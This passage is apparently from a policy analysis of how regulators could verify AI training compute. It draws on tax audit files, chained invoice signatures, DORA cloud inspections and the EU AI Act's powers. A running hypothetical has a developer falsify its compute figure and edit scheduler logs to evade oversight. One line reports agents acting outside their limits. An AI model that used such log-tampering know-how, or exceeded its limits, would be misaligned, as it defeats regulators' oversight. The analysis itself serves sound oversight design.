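A company that files only on request has until the audit to change its books. With monthly filing, the tax authority already has an earlier version, so a company that changes an old entry creates a discrepancy. The drawback is that the authority collects data on every company, including the great majority it will never audit.

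### Testing a small invented ledger

Suppose a small company sells computer parts and charges 20% VAT. Its audit file for March contains four invoices in euros. For each one, the debit is the amount the customer owes, and the credit is the sale plus VAT, as recorded in the company's accounts.

| Invoice | Customer | Price | VAT | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Alder | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
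| 102 | Birch | 500 | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| 104 | Cedar | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 | 2,200 |
| 105 | Alder | 800 | 160 | 960 | 960 |

Audit software can find four problems here in less than a second:

1. The debit and credit for invoice 104 differ by €200. Accounting programs normally refuse such an entry, so either the export is faulty or somebody changed the data afterward.
2. Invoice 103 is missing. The company may have canceled it, but it should then have a record of that.
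3. The VAT on the four invoices comes to €860, but the company declared only €700 on its tax return. The difference is exactly the VAT on invoice 105.
4. Birch's own file includes invoice 103, for €1,500 plus €300 VAT. Birch has claimed that €300 back from the tax authority, but the seller never declared it.

The company should have declared €1,160 in VAT, €460 more than it did. The first three tests need only the company's own records, so a careful cheat could pass them by renumbering the invoices and correcting the totals. That wouldn't work on the fourth test, because the company can't edit Birch's file.

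Norway's file also includes each customer's opening and closing balance, according to Infor's software documentation, *Electronic SAF-T Report Version 2 for country version Norway*. An auditor can therefore add the month's invoices to the opening balance, subtract the payments and check whether the result matches the closing balance.

A mismatch between two companies' records can have an innocent cause. For example, the buyer may have received a March invoice in April and entered it in April's accounts. Matching records can still be false, because two companies can agree to record a sale that never took place or to leave out a real one.

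### Portugal's chained invoices

Many Portuguese businesses have had to use certified invoicing software since 2011. The software uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature for each invoice. The tax authority has the matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them.

The software calculates the signature from five things:

- the date of the invoice
- the date and time when the software recorded it
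- its number
- its total
- the signature of the previous invoice in the same series

The last item links the invoices into a chain. In the invented ledger, the signature on invoice 104 would depend on the signature on 103. If the company deleted 103, a check of 104 against 102 would fail. The company could renumber 104 and sign it again, but that would change the signature on 104, so the company would also have to re-sign 105 and every later invoice.

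The customers would still have the original invoices, each printed with four characters of its signature, so an official could compare Cedar's copy with the company's new version. The tax authority would also have the original chain if the company had already filed its data for the month.

Someone can delete the most recent invoices without breaking the chain if they do it before the software issues another one or the company files. When the software runs on the seller's own computer, a seller who extracts the secret key can rebuild the whole chain. The chain also doesn't include sales that the seller recorded in another program or never recorded.

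Software could sign scheduler entries in the same way. The hypothetical developer would then have trouble altering the record of a 30-day run to show 14.3 days, if someone else had received the later signatures during the run. Otherwise the developer could delete the end of the log.

### Reporting each invoice as the company issues it

Some governments now collect invoice data without waiting for a monthly file. Poland's system, KSeF, receives and numbers each invoice before the customer gets it. Companies with sales above 200 million złoty had to start issuing invoices through KSeF in February 2026, and most others in April. In France, large and mid-sized companies had to start sending electronic invoices in September 2026 through approved platforms, which pass the data to the tax authority. Smaller companies have until September 2027.

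Germany introduced electronic invoicing between domestic businesses in January 2025, but the invoices don't automatically go to the tax office. A July 2025 amendment to the GoBD, the country's digital bookkeeping rules, allows companies to store only an invoice's structured data, unless the readable copy contains additional information relevant to tax (Fiscal Solutions' *Reminder*).

In March 2025, the EU adopted a directive that extends digital reporting to sales between businesses in different member states from July 2030. Sellers will normally have ten days after a sale to issue an electronic invoice, and will report the invoice data when they issue it. Buyers will generally report the same sales, so authorities can compare the two reports. Countries that already have domestic systems have until 2035 to align them with the EU's.

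A company that reports immediately has to decide whether to lie before it knows how the year will turn out. A similar duty for large training runs would create the same problem for a dishonest developer, which may not know in the first week whether the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

### How much more tax the authorities collect

Poland is the most commonly cited success. According to estimates for the European Commission, it failed to collect about 24% of the VAT due in 2015 and 11% in 2019. Poland introduced monthly audit files during those years, but it also introduced new controls on bank accounts and tougher penalties for fraud, so the audit files alone don't explain the drop.

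Electronic invoicing in Peru provides better evidence, because the government made groups of companies adopt it at different times. The economist Matthieu Bellon and three colleagues compared companies that had already adopted it with similar companies that hadn't. Reported sales and purchases rose by more than 5% in the first year, mostly among smaller companies.

Ecuador's tax authority wrote to companies whose declared revenue was lower than other records suggested, and the economists Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied the responses. Companies that corrected their returns reported more revenue, but they also claimed 96 cents of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue. The authority collected very little additional tax because it had good outside information about revenue but much less about costs. An AI developer confronted with an invoice for rented compute could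 similarly understate how much of that compute it used.

### Objections to standard files

The OECD expected a standard format to save businesses money, particularly those operating in several countries. That is plausible for multinationals, but a small shop may have to buy new software to produce a file that the tax authority never requests. Norway therefore exempts many small businesses. Peru's results suggest a drawback to such exemptions, since smaller companies changed their reporting most. This conflict would hardly arise in compute audits, because the expense of exporting a log would be minor for a developer that can afford 16,384 H100s.

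Security is a more serious concern. A database of invoices reveals every company's customers and prices, which would be valuable to competitors. In 2019 a hacker stole millions of people's personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency, which is now introducing SAF-T. A compute authority would need much less data, but a complete log of a developer's experiments could be worth more to a rival than most companies' invoices.

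Tax authorities may also collect more than they need. German auditors get an export only during an audit and within its scope, whereas under monthly filing no one decides whether an individual company's data is necessary. Portugal has repeatedly postponed a plan to collect companies' full accounts every year, after objections about how much the files would reveal.

None of these systems detects a sale that nobody entered. If the parts company takes €500 in cash and issues no invoice, its ledger still balances, its invoice numbers have no gaps and its chain of signatures is unbroken. The customer is often the only other person who knows about the sale, so some governments reward customers for requesting an invoice. São Paulo in Brazil gave them tax refunds and lottery tickets. The economist Joana Naritomi compared retailers, which sell mainly to consumers, with wholesalers, which don't, and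 found that the program raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. Portugal has run an invoice lottery since 2014, at first with cars as prizes.

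## Inspections of cloud and data center providers under EU financial law

EU financial regulators can already inspect cloud companies' data centers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA is the closest existing precedent for a compute audit because some of the companies it covers also rent out chips for training AI models. Tax authorities get some of their best evidence from third parties such as employers and customers, and for rented computing power, the third party is the cloud company.

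DORA has a different purpose, however. Inspectors visit a data center to check whether the banks' services there are secure and would survive a breakdown. Banks and insurers depend on a small number of technology suppliers, so a breakdown at one could stop payments or trading at many companies at once. Financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with a failure at an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*.

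### How the regulators choose providers

Under DORA, regulators inspect critical ICT (information and communication technology) third-party providers. Three EU agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, designate these providers. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers securities markets, and a third agency covers insurers and pension funds.

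Financial companies have to keep a register of their technology contracts, and the agencies use these registers to work out who depends on whom. Under the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, they consider:

- how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services
- how important the financial companies that rely on it are
- whether those companies use it for critical or important functions
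- how difficult it would be to replace

The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) describes how the agencies apply eleven more detailed criteria, six of them quantitative, when deciding which providers to designate. A provider then has six weeks to respond before the agencies decide. A provider they leave out can apply for designation, which costs €50,000 according to EBA's *DORA oversight*.

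The agencies published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Equinix among them, and InterXion is also on the list. Equinix and InterXion mainly provide buildings, power and cooling for machines that their customers own.

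These companies are important in AI computing, but the agencies chose them because banks rely on them. An AI developer that trains models in its own data center and sells nothing to banks could own a million chips without qualifying. A compute law would need its own test, such as the number of AI chips at a site.

The Lead Overseer for each provider is whichever of the three agencies is responsible for the financial customers that together hold the most assets. In practice, the agencies have pooled their staff since October 2024, so the provider deals with a joint organization. Providers pay fees for the oversight based on their turnover.

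### What the Lead Overseer may do

DORA gives the Lead Overseer three main ways to obtain information:

| Tool | What officials can do |
|---|---|
| Information request (Article 37) | Ask for contracts, policies, operational documents, and audit and incident reports |
| General investigation (Article 38) | Examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, interview other people who agree, request telephone and data traffic records |
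| Inspection (Article 39) | Enter head offices, operation centers and other business premises, and seal premises, books and records |

As in EU competition law, a provider may ignore a simple request for information but must answer a formal decision completely. The Lead Overseer must also issue a decision stating the subject and purpose of any investigation or inspection, but it doesn't need to suspect a breach. The provider can challenge the decision before the EU courts.

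Article 39 gives inspectors access to the full range of systems, devices and data "used for, or contributing to" services for financial companies. Its list of powers covers entry and sealing, while the express right to take certified copies is in Article 38. This separation may not matter in practice, because the guide expects inspectors to request documents and gather information on site. A compute law would still do better to put entry and copying in the same article, because a developer could otherwise argue that inspectors may look at its scheduler log but not copy it.

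The Lead Overseer must give the provider reasonable notice of an inspection, except in an emergency or crisis, or if notice would make the inspection ineffective. The last exception should cover a case where staff might delete records, although DORA does not define it further.

Such a visit would be harder to keep secret than a dawn raid, before which the Commission only has to consult the competition authority of the country concerned. The Lead Overseer has to consult the Oversight Forum, a committee that includes a senior official from each of the 27 member states, before using its powers. It must also inform the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers "in good time" before the inspection. For a cloud company with customers all over Europe, dozens of people could know about the visit in advance.

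Article 39 does not provide for police help if the provider refuses to let inspectors in, so the Lead Overseer has to rely on penalties and on the provider's fear of losing customers.

### Planning and running an inspection

According to the guide, the overseers assess each provider's risks once a year and use the results to write an annual plan that includes the year's main inspections. They send a draft to the provider, which has 15 days to explain how the planned work could affect customers outside finance. The provider therefore knows roughly which inspections to expect, but the overseers can add one if a new risk appears.

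A separate joint examination team for each provider carries out the work. Its members come from the three agencies and from the national authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers. Cybersecurity authorities and an authority from the provider's home country can also contribute staff. Members must have expertise in technology and operational risk, and a member of the Lead Overseer's staff coordinates them.

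Suppose a team wants to know whether a cloud company could keep a bank's payment system running if one of its data centers lost power. An inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The team reads the company's earlier reports and looks for gaps, such as a backup test with no recorded result.
2. It decides which subjects and sites to cover, and the Lead Overseer adopts the decision ordering the inspection.
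3. At the data center, team members divide up the subjects, examine the equipment and collect evidence.
4. The team writes a report of the facts and its preliminary findings, and the company checks it for errors.
5. After an internal quality check, the team discusses the main findings with the company at a closing meeting and prepares recommendations.

The guide describes an inspection as a way to learn what officials can't observe from their desks and to check whether a provider's reports are reliable. A compute audit has the same purpose. But the power test in this example has one correct record, which the company has little reason to forge, whereas the hypothetical developer with the 30-day training run would have prepared its log for the inspectors.

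The mixed team is worth copying because a compute authority may struggle to hire enough people who can read a scheduler log. It could borrow them from energy regulators, cybersecurity agencies or public supercomputing centers, and it could charge developers for the cost, as the Lead Overseer charges providers.

### From a finding to a recommendation

The Lead Overseer must adopt its recommendations within three months of completing an inspection. It might recommend that the provider install security updates faster or not hire a particular subcontractor. Before issuing a recommendation, it gives the provider 30 days to present evidence of how it would affect customers outside finance.

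Once the provider receives the recommendation, it has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. The overseers might then allow three to six months for a simple correction and up to two years for a complicated one. A provider could therefore wait about five months after an inspection before saying whether it intends to fix a problem.

The recommendations do not bind the provider. If it does not respond, or does not adequately explain why it will not follow them, the Lead Overseer must normally name it publicly and describe the problem. Being named could embarrass a cloud company that advertises its reliability.

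Non-binding recommendations make some sense for resilience, because engineers can reasonably disagree about how many backup systems are enough. They would make less sense for training compute, because a developer shouldn't be free to stand by a figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP if inspectors found that the true figure was 1.7 × 10^25.

### What happens if a provider refuses

A provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The Lead Overseer can impose it only after giving the provider at least 30 days to comply and an opportunity to be heard. The same penalty applies if a provider does not report what it has done about a recommendation, but not if it rejects the recommendation.

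For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum penalty is about €274,000 a day, or €50 million over the six months. In a dawn raid, the Commission can impose up to five times as much per day on the same company, as well as a separate fine of up to €100 million.

The daily penalty is meant to make a provider stop refusing an inspection, so it does little to punish a refusal that has already ended. A provider that kept inspectors out for three weeks and then let them in would owe nothing under these rules. That delay may be harmless when inspectors are checking a bank's backup system, but an AI developer could use it to rewrite many log entries.

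DORA's stronger threat runs through the provider's customers. If a provider opposes an inspection, the Lead Overseer must warn it that national authorities may make financial companies end their contracts with it. They can do the same if a provider leaves the risks named in a recommendation unaddressed:

1. The national authority tells the banks that use the provider about the risks.
2. The banks must take those risks into account.
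3. If a bank doesn't do enough, the authority warns it that a formal decision may follow within 60 days.
4. As a last resort, the authority orders the bank to suspend the service, or if necessary to end the contract.

Losing every bank in the EU would hurt even Amazon much more than a penalty of €274,000 a day. But the agencies designated these providers partly because banks would find them difficult to replace, so forcing banks to leave could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is supposed to prevent. Authorities must consider this risk before they act, and must give banks enough time to switch. The threat to make banks leave is more believable when it concerns one service that they can buy elsewhere.

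A compute authority could put similar pressure on a developer through its cloud provider, for example by forbidding the provider to start new training runs for a developer that refuses an audit. This would be easier to carry out, because delaying a training run doesn't interrupt salary payments. It would not work on a developer with its own data center.

### Data centers outside the EU

Several of the designated providers are American, and much of their hardware is outside Europe. A provider from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation, or financial companies are no longer allowed to use it. Under the guide, the subsidiary should have office space for inspections, and the authority and technical means to retrieve the information overseers request.

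A compute law could likewise require a developer's Dublin office to be able to retrieve the scheduler log of a cluster in Texas.

The Lead Overseer could visit the cluster itself only if the visit were necessary and directly related to services for EU financial companies, the provider consented, and the foreign authority did not object. Inspectors may then enter the site, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree, but they may not seal anything or summon the provider's representatives to explain a document.

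The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) signed a cooperation agreement with the British financial regulators on 12 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. They will typically notify the British regulators three to six weeks before an inspection in the UK, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. The provider must also consent, so a surprise visit is practically impossible.

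Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. If the Lead Overseer can't inspect abroad, it has to work with the documents it has and explain what it couldn't check. A compute authority could go further and treat any figure it couldn't check as unverified, which would give developers a reason to consent to inspections.

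### The first year of oversight

The European Supervisory Authorities finished preparing for oversight in 2025, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). In July 2026, PwC Legal wrote that the agencies had not yet taken enforcement action against any designated provider. The firm expects the main test of the oversight to come when recommendations force banks and providers to rewrite their contracts.

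The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no inspections have taken place, because the recommendations are confidential and the agencies normally publish only penalties and unjustified refusals. The ECB intends, however, to tell banks about the risks named in the recommendations that concern them. Libnanews' *Banks* reports this among the ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029, which also include a review of how dependent banks are on cloud companies.

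DORA is good evidence that legislators will let officials into commercial data centers, but it is too early to tell how well the inspections work. The UK's parallel regime is even newer. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the UK has designated nine critical third parties, including four global cloud and technology companies, and that regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial sector.

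### Whether an overseer could read AI training records

The Lead Overseer could not lawfully inspect a cloud company to check an AI developer's training compute. An inspection must serve the Lead Overseer's duties, which concern the risks that a provider poses to financial companies. The guide also excludes issues with services that a provider sells to customers outside regulated finance, such as most AI developers.

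Inspectors could still come across training records legitimately. Suppose the hypothetical developer rented its 16,384 H100s in a data center that also ran a bank's payment system, and it failed when the training run started. Inspectors investigating the failure could reasonably ask when the run began, how much power it drew and whether it shared equipment with the bank. Those records "contributed to" the bank's service fairly directly, but the number of training tokens did not, so the inspectors would have no good reason to ask for it.

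A bank that trains its own model on rented chips is a clearer case, because the cloud company is providing a service to a financial company. The overseers could examine the systems and records behind that service, but only to judge whether it was secure and reliable. However, few banks use anywhere near 10^25 FLOP to train a model.

An AI company could also become a critical provider if enough banks came to depend on its models. Inspectors could then enter its premises and examine how it protects and updates the models that banks use. Training records might help them assess, for example, whether an attacker could have tampered with a model, but the total number of operations used in training would rarely be relevant.

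The agencies designate a group's parent company where they can, but oversee only the subsidiaries that provide the relevant services to financial companies. So Google's AI researchers do not come under DORA just because Google Cloud does.

Even if inspectors saw something suspicious, they might be unable to use it. Suppose a capacity report showed that one customer had occupied 16,384 H100s for 30 days, and an inspector remembered that the customer had declared a run of 14.3 days. The agencies have no power to enforce the AI Act's compute threshold. DORA's secrecy rules also prohibit them from passing confidential information to another authority unless EU or national law provides for it. Legislators could add such a provision, but cloud companies might then become less open with financial inspectors.

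Secrecy also protects the provider's other customers, because one storage system may hold data from banks, hospitals and AI developers. The Lead Overseer must try to minimize disruption to customers outside finance. In a building run by Equinix or InterXion, the machines may belong to the customers. DORA lets inspectors enter the provider's premises, but it does not clearly entitle them to open an AI developer's cabinet of chips. A compute law should state whether they can, because otherwise a developer could keep inspectors away from its chips by renting floor space.

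AI developers that sell to banks may also face checks under their contracts, because DORA requires banks' technology contracts to include rights to audit and inspect the supplier. On 31 July 2026 the agencies published a statement on how financial companies should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement creates no new legal duties for AI providers but will probably lead banks to ask them harder questions. Those questions will concern cybersecurity and reliability, and a bank has no obvious reason to ask how many FLOP were used to train the model.

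### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

The United States has a much older law on banks' suppliers, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. It lets federal regulators examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself on its own premises. Regulators don't have to designate the supplier first. Congress had in mind work such as bookkeeping and check processing, long before banks rented computing power from Amazon.

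On paper, this gives examiners broad access, since they can look at nearly everything inside a bank. But like DORA, the Act covers only services for financial companies, so it would not let them audit an AI developer's training run on the same servers.

*Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* calls a 2019 visit by bank regulators to Amazon Web Services the first formal examination of a cloud provider. In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, where they focused on whether Amazon's systems and backups could withstand a failure. They could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops while accompanied by an employee, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (2019) adds that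 they were not allowed to take anything away.

When the examiners later asked for more documents, Amazon resisted and wanted to know how the Federal Reserve would store and use its data, who would have access and for how long, Banking Dive reported. These details all come from one Wall Street Journal article that relied on people familiar with the visit, so they may be incomplete.

If the account is right, the examiners had less access in practice than the Act seems to allow. An inspector who can read a scheduler log only on the developer's laptop can't search it properly, compare it with electricity records at the office, or prove later what it contained that day. Amazon's questions were still reasonable, and a compute law could settle them in advance with rules on storage, access and deletion. A developer would then have less excuse to negotiate while the inspectors waited.

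In November 2019 the Federal Reserve was considering whether to examine data storage companies more generally, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*. The Fed later began hiring more examiners for cloud providers.

Around the time of the April visit, a former Amazon employee was breaking into data that the bank Capital One stored on Amazon's servers. The examiners came from the same part of the Federal Reserve that supervised Capital One, but American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon* reports that they did not appear to know about the hack. They had come to look at backup systems, and checking those would not necessarily have revealed a break-in at one customer. A DORA team checking the same things could just as easily miss the hypothetical developer's cluster on the sixteenth day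 of its run.

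## What current AI laws let regulators check about training compute

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer about its training compute, but it has no right to enter the developer's premises to check the answer. Financial regulators can enter a cloud company's data center, but they have no good reason to ask how much compute an AI developer used there.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Act's definitions treat the Office and the Commission as the same body, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

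### From the threshold to a fine

The rules on compute are spread over several parts of the Act:

1. Article 51 sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold for models with systemic risk.
2. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. If the developer stays silent, the Commission can designate the model itself.
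3. Annex XI lists what the developer must document, including the number of parameters, the compute, the training time and the energy consumption.
4. Article 91 lets the Commission request these documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
5. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.
6. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

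The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left all of these provisions unchanged.

The hypothetical developer with the 30-day training run could pass many of these checks. It declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which doesn't require notification. Its Annex XI documents would contain the same false compute total and training time. The Commission could request the scheduler log under Article 91, which isn't limited to documents the developer already had to prepare, but the developer could edit the log before sending it.

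Article 91 covers only requests to the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to ask a cloud company how long the provider rented chips, or a chip vendor how many it sold. This is a serious gap because the Danish tax experiment suggests that records from third parties are much harder to falsify than a company's own.

Open-source developers may have even less documentation to show regulators. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that some are exempt from documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. A developer that underreported the compute of an open-source model could therefore avoid both the extra duties for systemic-risk models and the duty to document the compute.

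Fines under the AI Act are better designed than those for obstructing a dawn raid, because a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by obstructing. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million for failing to notify the Commission, and the same for ignoring a request, sending false information or refusing access to the model. But forging a log still makes financial sense if the developer thinks nobody will detect it, because an honest answer would reveal that it had failed to notify the Commission.

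The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the EU market. A developer might argue that this exclusion protects the records of an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that it must be able to ask about training because the duty to notify can arise during training. The Commission's argument seems stronger than the developer's if the developer plans to release the model in the EU, but much weaker if the developer intends to keep the model to itself.

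### What the compute guidelines add

The Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in compute estimates and require developers to keep records of how they made them, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. These records would be a good starting point for the kind of walk-through bank inspectors use.

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute.

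A false figure can therefore affect other companies. Suppose a company spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP modifying the hypothetical developer's model. That is more than a third of the declared figure (about 2.7 × 10^24), so the company would appear to be a provider with duties of its own, but it shouldn't be one because it spent less than a third of the true figure (about 5.7 × 10^24). The company has a reason to want the original figure checked but no way to check it.

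The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU courts can give a final interpretation of the AI Act. But the Commission would find it hard to fine a developer for an honest estimate that followed them.

### What an evaluation can reach

The European Commission's *Article 92* page, with the text as of 27 July 2026, says the Commission may request access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software use the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives, and the request must give reasons and a deadline, so an evaluation is never unannounced.

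The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what this access may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This keeps the developer from learning which tests they ran.

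Evaluators with access to the weights could count the parameters, but the hypothetical developer reported those truthfully. It lied about the number of tokens and the length of the training run, which evaluators could not determine from the finished weights.

Employee-level access is more promising, because some employees can open the scheduler log. The Commission could argue that it needs the log to assess whether the developer should have notified it. The developer would answer that Article 92 gives access to a model, and that the log belongs to the cluster that trained it. The regulation mentions infrastructure for hosting the model but not for training it, which favors the developer. But its list isn't exhaustive, and access must suit the aim of the evaluation, which favors the Commission. No court has decided the question.

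Even if the Commission won that argument, it would see the log remotely and after a warning. None of the articles on general-purpose models lets officials enter an office or data center, and an implementing regulation can't create a power the Act doesn't contain. The Commission could visit if the developer invited it.

If officials find a false figure, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to their preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose the fine. A request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court (European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)). Records kept for only a year or two could therefore be gone long before the deadline for a fine.

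### Where the right of entry does exist

The Commission can test an AI model, but it can't inspect the place where the developer trained it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) could easily mislead readers on this point. The confusion is understandable because the AI Act does contain a right to enter premises, but for AI systems rather than models.

An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot, built on a trained network called a model. AI systems come under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance (checking that products on sale follow the rules). The regulation lets national authorities make unannounced on-site inspections and enter business premises. An authority might use these powers to examine an AI system that screens job applicants.

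The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office similar powers over some systems. The new Article 75a covers systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, using the police if needed. A national judge may have to authorize the visit but can't review whether it is necessary. The same limit applies to inspections by the European Central Bank.

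The AI Office can also order the company to keep data and documents. In competition cases, the Commission is still considering whether to ask for this power.

Article 75a limits its on-site inspections to tasks "under this Section", and the rules on general-purpose models are in a different section of the AI Act. Legislators expressly granted a right to enter premises for systems and could easily have done the same for models. The European Court of Human Rights also requires a clear legal basis for entering business premises, so a general duty to supervise models would be a weak basis for inspecting them on site.

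Regulators may have one indirect route to compute records. Officials might visit the hypothetical developer's Dublin office to check whether its chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine, and come across the true scheduler log. Article 75a lets them use what they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to cover the whole AI Act, including the compute threshold. Financial inspectors under DORA would have much more trouble passing on the same log. But using the chatbot as a pretext to search for the log would probably conflict with the Deutsche Bahn judgment, and officials in Dublin might not be able to access the log of a cluster in Texas.

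### The inspection powers in the EU's platform laws

The EU's two main laws on large online platforms are examples of laws that let regulators inspect technology companies. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

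Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act and Article 69 of the Digital Services Act resemble the dawn raid powers in Regulation 1/2003, but they also let officials demand access to, and explanations of, a company's IT systems, algorithms and data handling. In a compute audit, an inspector with this power could make an engineer demonstrate how the scheduler records a job and explain any mismatch with the log. Article 69 also allows inspections of other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, so it could reach a platform's suppliers.

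| | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office | DMA and DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Copy records on site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seal premises | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for refusing | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for refusing access to the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover |
| Daily penalty | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

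The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act wouldn't let the Commission check a compute figure, even at a company such as Google that is subject to both. An inspection has to concern the company's duties as a gatekeeper or platform, and neither law sets a compute threshold.

The Commission doesn't seem to have publicly announced an inspection under either article. Its known cases have relied mainly on written requests and companies' own documents. For example, in January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms. It opened a DSA investigation of X over its Grok chatbot in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and fined Google €890 million under the DMA in July (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). The Commission can clearly bring large cases without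 a visit, but these mostly concern services that officials can also observe from outside, which they can't do with a finished training run.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

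Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers the Commission didn't name, reportedly including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, and covered those summaries and copyright. Mondaq doesn't list training compute as a subject of either set.

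According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies can ignore simple requests under EU competition law, but a developer would be unwise to ignore these letters, because Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits, a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment. These tests would make it less dependent on developers' claims about what a model can do, but they wouldn't show how long the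 developer trained it.

In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 says the replies were about safety and security, while Mondaq links the group of 30 to training data and copyright. Arab 48 adds that the requests don't mean any company has broken the rules.

It makes sense for the AI Office to start with safety. The largest developers have little reason to hide that their models exceed 10^25 FLOP, since nearly everyone assumes this. A smaller developer near the threshold has more reason to report a false figure, and we can learn little from these first requests about how the AI Office would handle such a case.

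### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't require developers to submit training logs or hire outside auditors, and it gives officials no right of entry. It protects certain employees who report violations, and they might be the state's best source of information about a hidden training run.

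New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows the Californian model, with the same threshold. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The department already examines banks and insurers, but the RAISE Act doesn't appear to give it a comparable right to enter an AI company and read its training records. Any such right would be subject to the constitutional limits on warrantless inspections. The hypothetical developer's true figure of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP is well below both states' thresholds, so it could ignore them in any case.

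## What the inspection regimes share and where they differ

Most of these regimes let officials enter a company's premises, but they differ widely in what officials need first. The AI Act row below covers only general-purpose models, because the Act's right of entry applies to AI systems.

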